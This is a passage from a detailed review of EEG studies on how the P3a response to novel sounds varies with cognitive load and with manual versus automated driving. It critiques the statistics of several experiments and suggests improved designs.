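Anirudh Unni and colleagues had devised this task, which suits a test of the P3a well because drivers use the same controls and follow the same kind of road in both conditions, with no separate device to operate. The added memory load was also considerable. Average NASA-TLX scores rose from 42 to 58 out of 100 (d = 1.53), and ratings of mental demand alone rose from 37 to 78.

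The paper concludes that the P3a was smaller in the hard condition, but the averages it gives are 1.429 microvolts for 0-back and 2.471 for 2-back, which would make it larger. It also gives 2.471 as the standard deviation for 2-back. A mean and a standard deviation are unlikely to match to three decimal places by chance, so one of them is probably a copying error. The abstract on the publisher's site repeats the conclusion and does not resolve the discrepancy.

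The paper also reports t(22) = 1.937, which helps a little. If the standard deviation of 2.471 is correct and the mean is wrong, the true 2-back mean would have to be roughly 0.3 to 0.8 microvolts to give that t value, assuming drivers' responses in the two conditions have a correlation of 0 to 0.8. If the mean is right, the P3a rose by about 1 microvolt when the task became harder.

The reported p value of .033 slightly favours the paper's conclusion that the P3a fell. In a one-sided test, statistical software would give .033 for the predicted fall but .967 for a rise of the same size. But the value is no evidence of direction if someone got it by halving a two-sided p value, which would be the same for a rise. The sign of t doesn't show the direction either, because the paper reports positive values both for the NASA-TLX scores, which rose, and for the P3a, which supposedly fell.

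Even if the P3a did get smaller, the evidence of a fall is weak, because the result is not significant in a two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers decide on it in advance, and Figalová and colleagues had predicted a fall. But they don't say they used one, and the p value of .002 for temporal demand in the same paper matches a two-sided test.

Figalová and colleagues measured the P3a only at Fz, which may have made an effect harder to detect. In the steering experiment, Fz was among the electrodes where the early P3a (up to 330 ms) shrank, but not among those where the late P3a did. If the same holds for drivers, Fz was insensitive to demand during nearly half of the measurement window, which ended at 353 ms. Analysing the drivers' recordings at electrodes nearer the middle of the head would test this without a new experiment, and publishing each driver's two values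 would settle which way the P3a changed.

### Repeating nouns and finding verbs

In a 2021 study, van der Heiden and colleagues at Utrecht used word tasks to study mental load separately from steering. In a simulated automated car, 24 people heard a series of nouns, each followed by a probe sound. They either repeated each noun or said a verb for what one does with the object, such as "cut" after "scissors". The P3a was smaller during these tasks than when people only rode in the car, but finding a verb reduced it no more than repeating the noun did.

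Repeating a noun reduced the response, but finding a verb did not detectably reduce it further. The simple rule about leftover attention predicts a further reduction if finding a verb takes more of the same attention. The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, though. If every participant did both tasks, 24 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a standardized effect of about 0.6, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

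A Utrecht master's thesis, *The influence of cognitive load combined with active responses on auditory susceptibility*, also used a spoken verb task and found a smaller P3a under load. The task didn't require people to look at anything or use their hands, so the reduction doesn't depend on either. *Auditory alerts and driving*, van der Heiden's doctoral thesis (2020), concludes from three experiments that automated driving and tasks that induce cognitive load can each make people less susceptible to auditory alerts. But "cognitive load" may be the wrong name for the cause if a harder task has no more effect than an easier one.

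Simply hearing a word might reduce the response to the next sound, whatever the listener does with the word. Janssen, Schutte and Kenemans (2024), in *Does level of cognitive load affect susceptibility?*, tested this by adding a condition in which people only listened to nouns. The participants, who were not driving, formed two groups of 16. Both groups had the listening-only condition, and in a second condition one group repeated the nouns while the other produced verbs. Novel sounds came either when the noun ended or 200 ms later, and the researchers compared the responses with those to novel sounds without a noun.

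The P3a was smaller when people repeated nouns or produced verbs, but not when they only listened. As before, producing a verb had no greater effect than repeating the noun. Janssen and colleagues conclude that having to answer aloud matters most, however simple the answer, and that the level of cognitive load does not affect the P3a.

The comparison of the two speaking tasks was between groups, which is a weaker test than comparing the same people on both tasks. With 16 people in each group, the difference would have to be about one standard deviation to give an 80% chance of detecting it. Two experiments have failed to find an effect of difficulty, but neither could rule out a small one.

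The timing may also have hidden a difference between the two tasks. The P3a peaks about 300 ms after a sound, so the researchers measured it roughly 300 to 500 ms after the end of the noun. At that point someone repeating the noun may be about to speak or already speaking, while someone producing a verb may still be searching memory for one. Speech and memory search could reduce the P3a by similar amounts. Playing the novel sounds at several later moments would show whether the harder task has a longer-lasting effect.

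Speaking can also interfere with the measurement. Muscles in the jaw and face produce electrical activity that reaches the electrodes, and a person's own voice can partly mask a sound in the headphones. To help separate these effects from the mental work of answering, a study could add one condition in which people silently move their lips and another in which they say the same meaningless syllable each time.

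Studies in cars should keep drivers from talking during the test or record when they do. If a driver talks with the safety driver in the automated condition but not in the manual one, the talking alone could make the P3a smaller in the automated condition. Silent speech may matter too. A driver in the 2-back condition might remember the signs by repeating "sixty, a hundred" under their breath, and nobody has tested whether that reduces the P3a.

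### The novelty-related negativity

Another difficulty is that novel sounds evoke more than one wave at about the same time. Janssen and colleagues found that a negative wave, which they call the novelty-related negativity, distorted their measurement of the P3a. Electrodes record the sum of all brain activity at that moment. If a P3a of 8 microvolts coincides with a negative wave of 1 microvolt, the electrode records 7 microvolts. If a task increases the negative wave to 3 microvolts, the electrode records 5, and the P3a seems to have shrunk although its size hasn't changed.

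There is some evidence that load can affect a negative wave in this way. *Novelty detection is enhanced when attention is otherwise engaged* (2014) used unusual pictures rather than sounds. A high memory load went with a larger N2, a negative wave over the front of the head that precedes the P3a. The P3a was smaller too, but a second experiment traced this to the pictures being irrelevant to the task, since irrelevant pictures still produced a reduced P3a when memory load was low. An experimenter who had changed both memory load and relevance at once and measured only the P3a would have attributed the reduction to memory load.

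Janssen and colleagues used a vector filter to deal with the overlap. Filters of this general kind work because waves from different sources in the brain spread differently over the scalp. Such a filter gives each electrode a weight and adds the weighted voltages so that the unwanted wave cancels and part of the wanted one remains.

An invented example with two electrodes shows the principle. Suppose that a P3a of strength a adds a microvolts at FCz and 0.6a at Pz, an electrode further back. A negative wave of strength b takes away b at FCz but only 0.2b at Pz. Subtracting a fifth of the FCz voltage from the Pz voltage then gives

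(0.6a − 0.2b) − 0.2(a − b) = 0.4a

The negative wave has disappeared, and dividing the result by 0.4 gives the strength of the P3a:

| | Without the task | With the task |
|---|---|---|
| True P3a, a | 8 | 8 |
| Negative wave, b | 1 | 3 |
| Voltage at FCz | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Voltage at Pz | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Pz minus a fifth of FCz | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| P3a after filtering | 8 | 8 |

Dividing by 0.4 also magnifies the noise, in this example by about two and a half times if the noise at the two electrodes is independent. This effect grows as the two waves' patterns on the scalp become more similar. An inaccurate estimate of how each wave spreads can also leave some of the negative wave in the result or distort a real change in the P3a.

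The earlier driving studies did not separate the two waves, so a larger negative wave could explain some of the reductions they found. It is unlikely to explain everything in the steering experiment, because a long-lasting negative wave would have made the RON more negative, but the RON became less negative. A brief negative wave that ended before about 450 ms could still have reduced the early and late P3a. The strong high-pass filter in that experiment complicates the argument about the RON, since such a filter can shrink the RON along with the P3a. Anyone with the original recordings could repeat the analysis with a vector filter.

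### Doing a task or finding it hard

The evidence that the P3a falls when people perform a task is fairly strong. It was smaller when people kept a line steady than when they only watched it, and smaller when they responded to a word than when they only heard it. The two tasks have little in common, and in both comparisons people saw or heard much the same things whether or not they were doing the task.

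The evidence that the response shrinks further as a task gets harder is much weaker than the evidence that it shrinks when the task begins. The steering experiment supports a further drop only in its counts of individuals. The speed-sign study's results contradict each other, and neither experiment with nouns and verbs found any effect of difficulty. In Kramer, Trejo and Humphrey's study of radar operators, the P300 similarly shrank when the radar task began but did not shrink further when the task got harder.

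Some other experiments did find an effect of difficulty, but in different phases of the response. Scheer and colleagues cite a study by Dyke and colleagues in which a harder game of Tetris reduced only the early P3a. They also cite studies by Escera and colleagues and by SanMiguel and colleagues in which memory load changed only the late P3a. Different kinds of demand may well affect different phases, but a researcher who accepts a reduction in either phase as confirmation has two chances to find one by luck.

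Another possibility is that the P3a depends on how firmly people commit themselves to a task. In *High cognitive load abolishes auditory distraction in short-term memory*, Hughes, Hurlstone and colleagues offer an account based on task engagement as an alternative to one based on working memory. Such an account could explain why, in steering, what the stick controlled mattered more than how the line moved. A person can centre a stick that sets speed and think about something else for a moment, but if the stick sets acceleration, the line may still be turning after it is centred, so they can't safely let their mind wander. Answering a word also requires commitment, and repeating a noun may require about as much as finding a verb.

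For now, a smaller P3a is better evidence that a driver is occupied than that the driver's task is hard. Finding a smaller P3a on a busy road than on a quiet one is not enough to conclude that the difference measures how much harder the busy road is.

A better test would include at least three levels of driving difficulty and a recorded drive to watch. Figalová and colleagues recommend testing 0-, 1-, 2- and 3-back with each participant. Researchers would set the difficulty levels for each driver and keep the drivers silent. If the P3a follows demand, it should fall with each increase in difficulty. If it only reflects whether the driver is occupied, it should drop once, between watching and the easiest drive, and then stay about the same.

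## Comparing manual and automated driving

If the P3a shrinks when a driver is occupied, it should be larger in an automated car, where the driver has less to do. Van der Heiden and colleagues found a larger P3a under automation in a simulator, but Figalová and colleagues found a smaller one on a test track. A third study measured the response to tones that drivers had to answer, and that response was also smaller under automation. "Automated driving" meant different things in the three studies, so comparing their results requires taking the conditions into account.

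### Choosing the conditions

Automation takes over the steering and the pedals, but it can also change what drivers see, how much they move, what they are responsible for and how bored they become. Researchers have used five conditions (a still picture of the road, a video of a drive, manual driving, Level 2 automation and Level 3 automation), and any two of them differ in more than one way.

| Comparison | Main difference | What else may differ |
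|---|---|---|
| Still picture and video | The road scene moves | Boredom, interest in the scene |
| Video and manual driving | The person controls the car | Hand and eye movements, worry about mistakes, details of the route |
| Level 2 and manual driving | The car steers, but the driver must still watch | Movement, unfamiliarity with automation, trust in the car |
| Level 3 and Level 2 | The driver no longer has to supervise | Where the driver looks, sleepiness, any failures that occur at only one level |
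| Level 3 and manual driving | The driver neither steers nor supervises | All of the above |

Measuring the P3a while people look at a still picture shows how large it is when they have no driving to do. Without this baseline, researchers can compare manual and automated driving with each other but can't tell how far either reduces the response.

A video is cheap and easy to repeat, but the viewer can't take over and has no reason to prepare to. It may also show a different drive from the one the participant steers. Li, Kambara and Koike (2025), in *Neural signatures of engagement in driving*, criticise such comparisons for mixing the effect of control with differences in visual motion, sound and the feeling of movement. They had 11 people drive a racing simulator for 15 to 20 minutes and then watch a replay of their own drive, so the picture was identical in both conditions. During the replay,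 participants kept their hands on their knees and were asked to monitor the drive as if overseeing an automated car.

But the replay has to come after the drive, so in a P3a study habituation would make the response smaller during the replay even if control made no difference. Researchers could avoid this by recording the drive on an earlier day, or by showing each participant someone else's drive. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a replay doesn't fully reproduce the demands of Level 2 or Level 3, such as being ready to take over.

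In a real automated car, researchers can compare Level 2 with Level 3 by changing only the instructions to drivers. The comparison depends on drivers believing and following those instructions. They may stop watching at Level 2 if they trust the car, or keep watching at Level 3 if they don't. An eye tracker would help to show whether drivers supervised the car differently in the two conditions.

Researchers also have to decide what Level 3 drivers do with their free time. In ordinary use, many will pick up a phone, but a phone task could reduce the P3a by itself, as repeating nouns and finding verbs did in *The effect of cognitive load on auditory susceptibility during automated driving*. Leaving drivers idle isolates the effect of automation better but is less realistic than giving them a phone. A study with enough time could include both conditions.

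### A recorded drive in a simulator

Van der Heiden and colleagues tested 18 students aged 20 to 25, who had held a driving licence for two weeks to six years. The students sat at a 29-inch screen with a steering wheel and pedals. In the manual condition, they drove two laps of a route with a single-lane road and a stretch of motorway, among other cars. In the automated condition, they watched a recording of an experimenter driving the route. The recording included the simulator's start-up screens so that it looked like a live simulation. In the stationary condition, they looked at a screenshot of the road.

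Participants kept their hands on the wheel in all three conditions, which made their posture more similar. The researchers told them to stay focused on the screen when they were not driving.

The paper describes the recorded drive as Level 3 or higher, because the car changed lanes by itself and needed nothing from the driver. But participants had to keep watching the road, which Level 3 doesn't require, and could not take over, which a Level 3 driver may have to do. They were more like attentive passengers.

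The P3a averaged 10.3 microvolts in the stationary condition, 7.8 in automated driving and 6.2 in manual driving. All three differences were significant (p < .001 for stationary against manual, p = .008 for stationary against automated and p = .048 for automated against manual).

Replacing the still picture with a video lowered the P3a by 2.5 microvolts, and having to drive lowered it by another 1.6. More than half of the total drop occurred without anyone controlling the car. This comparison can't show whether the moving scene occupied people or the still picture bored them so much that they listened to the sounds.

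The evidence that the P3a is larger during automated driving than during manual driving is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.6-microvolt difference, calculated from the p value, runs from just above zero to about 3.2 microvolts, so the true difference could be negligible or twice the observed one.

Half of the students pressed a button for the deviant tone, and the other half did not respond to any of the sounds. The P3a to environmental sounds averaged 9.6 microvolts in the active group and 6.6 in the passive group (F(1,16) = 8.00, p = .01). The paper gives an effect size of 0.67, using a formula meant for within-subject comparisons. For two separate groups of nine, the same F value corresponds to a d of about 1.3. The researchers found no significant interaction between instruction and driving condition, and in their plot both groups had the highest average in the stationary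 condition and the lowest in manual driving.

The paper compares the active group to Level 3 drivers, who must respond to a take-over request, and the passive group to Level 4 drivers, whose car can handle the situation if they don't respond. On that basis, it suggests that alerts may be less effective at Level 4. The comparison is loose because the active group had to respond to a tone about every 23 seconds, while a Level 3 driver may go a whole journey without a request. Level 3 drivers get little practice in listening for requests, so the active group's results may be a poor guide to what happens at Level 3.

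Reaction times to the deviant tone averaged 594 ms in manual driving, 551 ms in the automated condition and 545 ms in the stationary condition. These differences were not significant, but only nine people pressed the button, so the study could easily have missed a real slowing.

### Three drives on a test track

Figalová and colleagues tested 30 people in a real car. The participants came from the general population, had an average age of 40 and had no experience of automated cars. Each drove manually, at Level 2 and at Level 3. Before each drive, a video explained what the car could do and what the driver's task was, with separate instructions for Level 2 and Level 3.

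At Level 2, drivers had to supervise the car constantly. At Level 3, they learned that they could relax and enjoy the ride unless the car asked them to take over, which it never did. The car followed the same route at the same speeds at both levels, and drivers had no other task.

The only planned difference in events was a slow drift to the right about seven minutes into the Level 2 drive. The safety driver triggered this fault on a straight section, with no danger of a collision. If the driver didn't correct the drift, the safety driver steered the car back into the lane without explaining, because talking would have interfered with the sounds and the EEG.

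Six of the 30 drivers (20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%) missed the fault. This is a high rate for people who had just been told that they must supervise the car, although they may have relied on the safety driver beside them, who was also supervising it.

The lane departure complicates the comparison between the two levels. Drivers who noticed it learned that the car could fail, and may have watched more closely afterwards. Because the order of drives was balanced, about half of the participants did the Level 2 drive first, so some of them may have found it hard to relax at Level 3. The first block of sounds ended after five and a half minutes, before the lane departure. Comparing only that block in drivers who did Level 3 first would avoid both problems, but would leave few participants and only 30 novel sounds per drive.

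Figalová and colleagues had expected the P3a to be about the same at Level 2 as in manual driving, and larger at Level 3. Instead it was largest in manual driving:

| | Manual | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P3a | 1.436 µV | 1.046 µV | 0.920 µV |
| Standard deviation between people | 1.243 µV | 0.921 µV | 1.006 µV |
| Estimated drop from manual | – | 0.422 µV | 0.576 µV |
| Standard error of the drop | – | 0.211 µV | 0.208 µV |
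| p value | – | .045 | .011 |

The estimated drops differ slightly from the differences between the averages, probably because they come from a statistical model that can include people with missing data. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.01 to 0.84 microvolts for Level 2 and 0.17 to 0.98 for Level 3. The Level 3 result is therefore fairly convincing, but the Level 2 result is about as fragile as the difference between automated and manual driving in the Utrecht study.

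Drivers' own ratings followed a different pattern. On the NASA-TLX, they rated Level 3 as less demanding than both manual driving and Level 2, which did not differ significantly from each other. The averages of the six scales work out at 5.4 for manual driving, 5.9 for Level 2 and 3.0 for Level 3. (The paper gives the difference between manual driving and Level 3 as 3.5 points, but its own averages give 2.4, which also fits the effect size it reports.)

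Level 2 felt no easier than manual driving, possibly because supervising the car saved drivers some physical work but no mental work. On the separate scales, physical demand fell from 6.3 in manual driving to 4.9 at Level 2, which was not a significant change, while mental demand was 6.8 in manual driving and 7.4 at Level 2. Drivers were also more frustrated at Level 2 than at Level 3.

Ratings from other studies on real roads are inconsistent. Figalová and colleagues cite Stapel and others, who found similar ratings for manual driving and Level 2 among people new to automation, and Kim and others, who found that Level 2 felt more demanding. But Kim's study had only eight participants, all members of the project team. Várhelyi and others found no difference between manual driving and Level 3 on a German motorway. Drivers may find it easier to relax at Level 3 on a quiet test track than on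 a motorway.

The same experiment also produced evidence of sleepiness. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), the 23 participants analysed rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier on a nine-point scale after the Level 3 drive than after manual driving (p = .039). At an electrode near the front of the head, alpha power (the strength of brain rhythms at 8 to 12 cycles per second) was higher at Level 3. Theta power (4 to 8 cycles per second) was lower. The researchers interpret the higher alpha power as drowsiness and the lower theta power as a lower mental workload. Level 2 and manual driving did not differ significantly on these measures.

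The P3a was smaller at Level 2 than in manual driving, although drivers found the two about equally demanding and their alpha and theta power showed no clear difference. It was also smaller at Level 3, which drivers found easier than manual driving. If the P3a measured only how much attention a task leaves over, researchers would expect it to be about the same at Level 2 as in manual driving, and larger at Level 3.

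### Whether Level 2 differs from Level 3

The P3a was slightly smaller at Level 3 than at Level 2, but the paper reports only tests of each level against manual driving, not of the difference between the two. The results therefore do not show that the response falls step by step as automation increases, or that the duty to supervise makes no difference.

In the published model, the response is 0.576 microvolts smaller at Level 3 than in manual driving and 0.422 smaller at Level 2, a difference of 0.154 between the two levels. If this difference has the same standard error as the others, about 0.21, its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.26 to 0.57. The response at Level 3 could therefore be somewhat larger than at Level 2, or smaller by more than the estimated difference between Level 2 and manual driving.

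A study designed to detect such a small difference would have to be very large. The standard error is the standard deviation of the drivers' individual differences divided by the square root of the number of drivers, so the standard deviation is

0.21 × √30 = 1.15 microvolts

and the effect size is

d = 0.154/1.15 = 0.13

The formula for 80% power then gives

n = 7.85/0.13² + 2

or about 440 drivers if d is not rounded. Using the raw averages instead, the levels differ by only 0.126 microvolts, and the study would need about 660.

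A study would need fewer drivers if each person's responses at Level 2 and Level 3 were more alike than their responses in manual and automated driving. This is plausible because the driver sits still at both levels. If the standard deviation of the differences were 0.8 microvolts instead of 1.15, detecting a difference of 0.154 microvolts would take about 214 drivers. That is still seven times as many as in the test-track study, and each driver would need about two hours, a safety driver and a prototype car.

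Such a small difference may not be worth pursuing. A more practical study would look for a larger one, such as 0.5 microvolts, which would take about 44 drivers, assuming the original standard deviation. If it found no difference, researchers could rule out a large effect of supervision.

### Answering tones during partial automation

Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, used an active test. Twenty people aged 22 to 34, with no experience of automated driving, drove in a simulator with a car seat and five screens. The route was a rural road with gentle curves and light oncoming traffic. In the automated drives, the car steered and controlled its speed, but the researchers warned drivers that it was not fully reliable. It sometimes strayed slightly within its lane, and drivers could correct it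 or wait for it to correct itself. This setup is much closer to Level 2 driving than watching a video.

Each participant completed six drives of about five minutes, three manual and three automated. In each mode, one drive was at 70 km/h, one at 120 km/h and one at a speed the driver found comfortable. The researchers randomised the order but never put three automated drives in a row, to limit fatigue.

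Drivers heard a tone about once a second. Four out of five tones were at 800 Hz and the rest were at 1200 Hz. Drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel when they heard a 1200 Hz tone. The test included no environmental sounds. The researchers measured the P3 to the 1200 Hz tones over the centre and back of the head, so it was mainly a P3b, whereas the other two studies measured the P3a.

The P3 was smaller in automated than in manual driving (F = 5.181, p < .05, partial eta squared = .245). Partial eta squared is the share of variation an effect accounts for after excluding variation due to the study's other factors. The paper shows the average amplitudes only in a graph.

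The reported effect size fits an analysis of 17 people better than one of 20, so the P3 analysis may have left out three participants. The result would be significant either way, with a d of about 0.5. The effect is almost exactly as large as the difference between automated and manual driving in the Utrecht study, but in the opposite direction.

Drivers also rated the automated drives as less mentally demanding. Their sleepiness ratings did not differ between manual and automated driving, and neither did their performance on the tone task. The task was so easy that accuracy was above 98% in every condition, which left little room for a difference. Average reaction times ranged from 363 to 377 ms. The N1, the earlier brain response to the tones, did not change either.

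Speed had no detectable effect on the P3, even though drivers found 120 km/h more demanding than 70 km/h. The P3 declined steadily over the six drives, as drivers became sleepier. Because the order of the drives was random, this decline should have affected manual and automated drives about equally.

Solís-Marcos and colleagues measured the P3 as the highest point of the wave between 250 and 400 ms, searching across several electrodes. Noise can raise this peak, so if steering disturbed the recordings, it could explain some of the larger P3 in manual driving. The researchers reduced this risk by removing eye and muscle activity, but repeating the analysis with the mean amplitude at fixed electrodes would be a better check.

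### Where the results conflict

| | van der Heiden and colleagues | Figalová and colleagues | Solís-Marcos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Desktop simulator | Prototype car on a closed track | Simulator with five screens |
| Participants | 18 students | 30 drivers from the general population | 20 young adults |
| Automated condition | Video, with no way to take over | Level 2 and Level 3 | Level 2 |
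| Time in each kind of driving | Four blocks of 5 min | One drive of 17 min | Three drives of 5 min |
| Response to the sounds | Half pressed a button, half did nothing | None | All pressed a button |
| What the researchers measured | P3a to environmental sounds | P3a to environmental sounds | P3, mainly P3b, to tones |
| Manual driving | 6.2 µV | 1.436 µV | Shown only in a graph |
| Automated driving | 7.8 µV | 1.046 µV (Level 2), 0.920 µV (Level 3) | Shown only in a graph |
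| Change under automation | Larger, d = 0.5 | Smaller, d = 0.4 (Level 2) and 0.5 (Level 3) | Smaller, d = about 0.5 |

The microvolt values in the first two columns are not directly comparable, because the studies used different reference electrodes and slightly different time windows. Both studies measured the P3a to rare environmental sounds that needed no response, but the response was 26% larger in automated than in manual driving in Utrecht, and 27% to 36% smaller on the test track.

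This conflict is also less direct than it seems, because the Utrecht result combines nine students who were listening for a tone with nine who were not, while everyone on the test track could ignore all the sounds. The Utrecht paper doesn't test automated against manual driving separately in the nine students who weren't listening for a tone, the only ones whose task was comparable to the one on the test track.

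Only the Utrecht study included a stationary condition, so the studies do not disagree about whether driving reduces the P3a compared with doing nothing. Van der Heiden and colleagues cite Wester's doctoral thesis, which found that the reduction also occurs on a real road. If Figalová and colleagues had tested people in a parked car, they might have found the largest response there, followed by manual driving and then automation, but their results are equally compatible with a larger response in manual driving than in a parked car.

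Solís-Marcos and colleagues found a smaller response under automation, as on the test track, but they used a simulator, so simulators do not always produce a larger response under automation. However, they measured a different brain response to sounds with a different purpose, so their study can't settle which of the two P3a results is right. Existing recordings may allow a closer comparison. The nine active students in Utrecht also pressed a button for a rare tone, and analysing their P3b to that tone would show whether it was smaller during the video, as Solís-Marcos and colleagues would predict.

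Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two studies found opposite effects of automation on the P3a. The effect sizes are 0.51 in one direction and, for Level 3, 0.51 in the other, a gap of 1.02. Their standard errors are about 0.25 and 0.19, so the gap has a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.19²), or about 0.31. If automation had the same effect in both studies, a gap this large, more than three times its standard error, would occur by chance slightly more than once in a thousand times.

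This calculation assumes that the results would have been published whatever they showed. If journals mostly publish significant differences, the published effects from small studies of a near-zero effect will be large and in both directions. With 18 people, an effect has to be at least about 0.50 to be significant, and the Utrecht effect was 0.51. The Level 2 result on the test track was similarly close to the threshold, and only the Level 3 result was clearly beyond it. One or both of the results close to the threshold may therefore be largely due to chance, and repeating either study would be more useful than trying another new design.

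### Comparisons since 2024

More recent comparisons of manual and automated driving show how automation affects alertness and where drivers look. They have mostly used measures other than the response to sounds, and they don't add a fourth result on the P3a.

In *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), 28 people drove a simulator manually for an hour and supervised a partially automated car for another hour. Their alpha, beta and theta EEG power was higher under automation, and their eyes were closed for more of the time. All these measures also rose during both drives. The researchers interpret the results as greater fatigue and less vigilance under automation. Each drive was more than three times as long as a drive on the test track, so the findings may be more relevant to commuting than those of the shorter studies.

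Li and colleagues found a different pattern. Theta power at the front of the head and alpha power at the back were both higher during manual driving than during the replay. The researchers suggest that the extra alpha activity helps drivers filter out information they don't need, rather than indicating drowsiness.

These studies disagree as much as the P3a studies do:

| | Alpha power under automation | Theta power under automation |
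|---|---|---|
| Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, Level 3 on a test track | Higher | Lower |
| Scanlon and colleagues, supervised automation in a simulator | Higher | Higher |
| Li and colleagues, replay in a simulator | Lower | Lower |

Some of the disagreement may come from where alpha activity was measured, since it can have different causes at the back and front of the head. The drives also differed in length, and in Li's study the manual drive always came first. Even so, the conflicting results in the table suggest that background EEG is not a reliable way to decide which P3a result is correct.

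Eye movements show more directly what automation changes. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) compared manual driving, automated driving and the transitions between them in a simulator. Drivers looked at a tablet least often during manual driving and most often during the transitions. They checked the speedometer less when the car was driving itself. Automation affected where drivers looked as well as how much they had to do, and a driver who looks at a tablet may also listen differently.

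An experiment to resolve the conflict would test the same drivers, with the same sounds and instructions, in a simulator and in a real car. Each setting would include a stationary condition, manual driving and Level 2 automation, with no staged failure until the last block. For an effect size of 0.5, the experiment would need at least 34 drivers to compare manual and automated driving within each setting, and more to test whether the effect differs between the simulator and the real car. An eye tracker would show whether drivers using Level 2 were supervising the car or had stopped looking at the road.

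## What a smaller or larger response means

On the test track, drivers had a smaller P3a when the car drove itself than when they steered, while in the Utrecht simulator they had a larger one. A weak response to a bark can have several causes. The driver may be too busy to attend to it, may have stopped caring about outside sounds, may be sleepy or lost in thought, or may be absorbed in a first ride in an automated car. These explanations predict different results for the driving conditions:

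| | Stationary | Manual | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: driving uses up attention | Largest | Smallest, or close to it | Similar to manual, if supervising is as demanding | Close to stationary |
| Relevance: outside sounds matter more to someone who is steering | Small | Largest | Slightly smaller | Smaller again |
| Low arousal: drivers with little to do get sleepy or drift into thought | Small | Largest | Smaller, mostly late in the drive | Smallest |
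| Novelty: a first automated ride absorbs the driver | Unaffected | Unaffected | Smaller at first | Smaller at first |
| Result in the Utrecht simulator | Largest | Smallest | Not tested | In between (recorded drive) |
| Result on the test track | Not tested | Largest | Smaller | Smaller |

The track result fits relevance, low arousal and novelty about equally well. The Utrecht result fits competition best.

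### Competition for limited attention

Most P3a studies of driving assume that the sounds and the driving compete for attention. Two theories describe this competition in more detail. Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several partly separate supplies of attention, such as one for seeing and one for hearing, so two tasks interfere most when they need the same supply. According to Nilli Lavie's load theory, a task with a lot to perceive leaves little capacity for distractions, while a task that fills working memory makes distractions harder to ignore.

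In *Event-related potential evidence that working memory …*, Kamal, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether visual memory tasks reduce the response to ignored sounds. Nineteen young adults watched a silent nature film, did a memory task on a monitor, or did one in a virtual-reality headset. In the headset, objects appeared on the screen of a theatre for 5 seconds and were then hidden behind a curtain for 15 seconds. Participants then had to pick out the same objects and put them on a pedestal in the right order.

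During the film and the two memory tasks, participants heard a standard tone that alternated with six kinds of unusual sound. All six evoked an early negative wave, which did not change significantly with the visual task. Only white noise and environmental sounds evoked a P3a, and it was smaller during both memory tasks than during the film (F(2,36) = 15.75, p < .001). The P3a did not differ significantly between the two memory tasks, so the experiment gives no evidence that virtual reality is especially effective at shutting out sounds.

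This is good evidence that visual work can reduce the P3a to unrelated sounds. If the reason is that the visual work and the sounds compete for attention, they must share a supply of attention that is not specific to hearing. The result fits Lavie's theory less well, because under that theory a full working memory should have made the sounds more distracting.

But the film differed from the memory tasks in more than difficulty. People watching a film can easily listen to the sounds as well, as Kamal and colleagues acknowledge. They describe an earlier experiment in which people asked to attend to both a hard visual task and sounds could still detect the rare sounds. Participants in the 2026 experiment may therefore have chosen to listen during the film but not during the memory tasks. They could also remember the objects by silently repeating their names, and Janssen and colleagues found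 in their noun experiments that speaking aloud reduces the P3a. Finally, the P3a to environmental sounds peaked at about 215 ms, compared with 354 ms on the test track, so the two studies may have measured different phases of the response.

Earlier studies disagree about how memory load affects the P3a. According to Kamal and colleagues, two studies found a smaller P3a when a visual n-back task was harder, and a third found no significant effect. But the P3a to irrelevant changes in pitch grew when people had to remember the duration of the previous sound. Apparently, a memory task that makes people listen can increase the P3a by more than any competition for attention reduces it.

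Competition alone does not easily explain the track result. Manual driving there was easy, and the participants had held a licence for almost 20 years on average. Figalová and colleagues suggest that the P3a may stop being sensitive to differences in demand when demand is this low. That could explain equal responses in manual and automated driving, but not a larger response in manual driving.

Competition could produce that order only if automated driving took more attention than steering. This is possible at Level 2, where drivers may underestimate the work of supervising. It is much less likely at Level 3, where the researchers told drivers to relax and the drivers rated the ride as less demanding.

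### Whether outside sounds matter more to someone who is steering

Figalová and colleagues propose that drivers give outside sounds more weight when they steer. A manual driver constantly combines what they see, hear and feel to keep track of what the car is doing. In an automated car, they argue, displays and alerts draw attention inside the vehicle, and outside sounds become less important. This is top-down control, in which a person's goals decide what gets attention, rather than bottom-up control, in which a striking sound captures it.

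The idea agrees with what researchers generally think the P3a reflects. *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, for example, associates it with orienting to unexpected or significant events. A sound can become significant because of what the listener is trying to do.

Figalová and colleagues cite Cahn and Polich's *Meditation (Vipassana) and the P3a event-related brain potential* (2009) as evidence that goals can change the response. Sixteen meditators with an average of 20 years' experience sat with their eyes closed. In one session they meditated by moving their attention through the body from head to toe, observing each sensation without reacting to it. In the other they let their minds wander through unemotional thoughts and memories. After 25 minutes of each, they heard 250 sounds that needed no response. Of these, 80% were standard tones,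 10% were higher tones and 10% were bursts of white noise.

The P3a to the noise averaged 3.3 microvolts during meditation and 5.4 during mind wandering (F(1,15) = 6.84, which gives a d of about 0.65). People who meditated longer each day showed a greater reduction at the front of the head. Cahn and Polich conclude that meditation made the brain less reactive to distracting sounds.

The experiment shows that the P3a can change without any change in what people see or do with their hands, but not that people reduced the response directly. Scanning the body for faint sensations takes concentration, so meditation may have left less attention for the noise, as a memory task might. Each average was also based on only about 20 usable noise bursts per person.

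Other meditation research does not settle this. The review *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation* describes a study in which the P3 was smaller when people counted breaths than when they identified tones, even if they had never meditated. A smaller P3 therefore doesn't require years of training, but the tones were relevant to the comparison task. *Meditation and auditory attention* (Biedermann, de Lissa and colleagues, 2016) followed up Cahn and Polich's work but examined only earlier waves. It found a smaller N1 during meditation in beginners but not in experts, whereas Cahn and Polich's experts had a smaller N1 at the front of the head in response to the noise.

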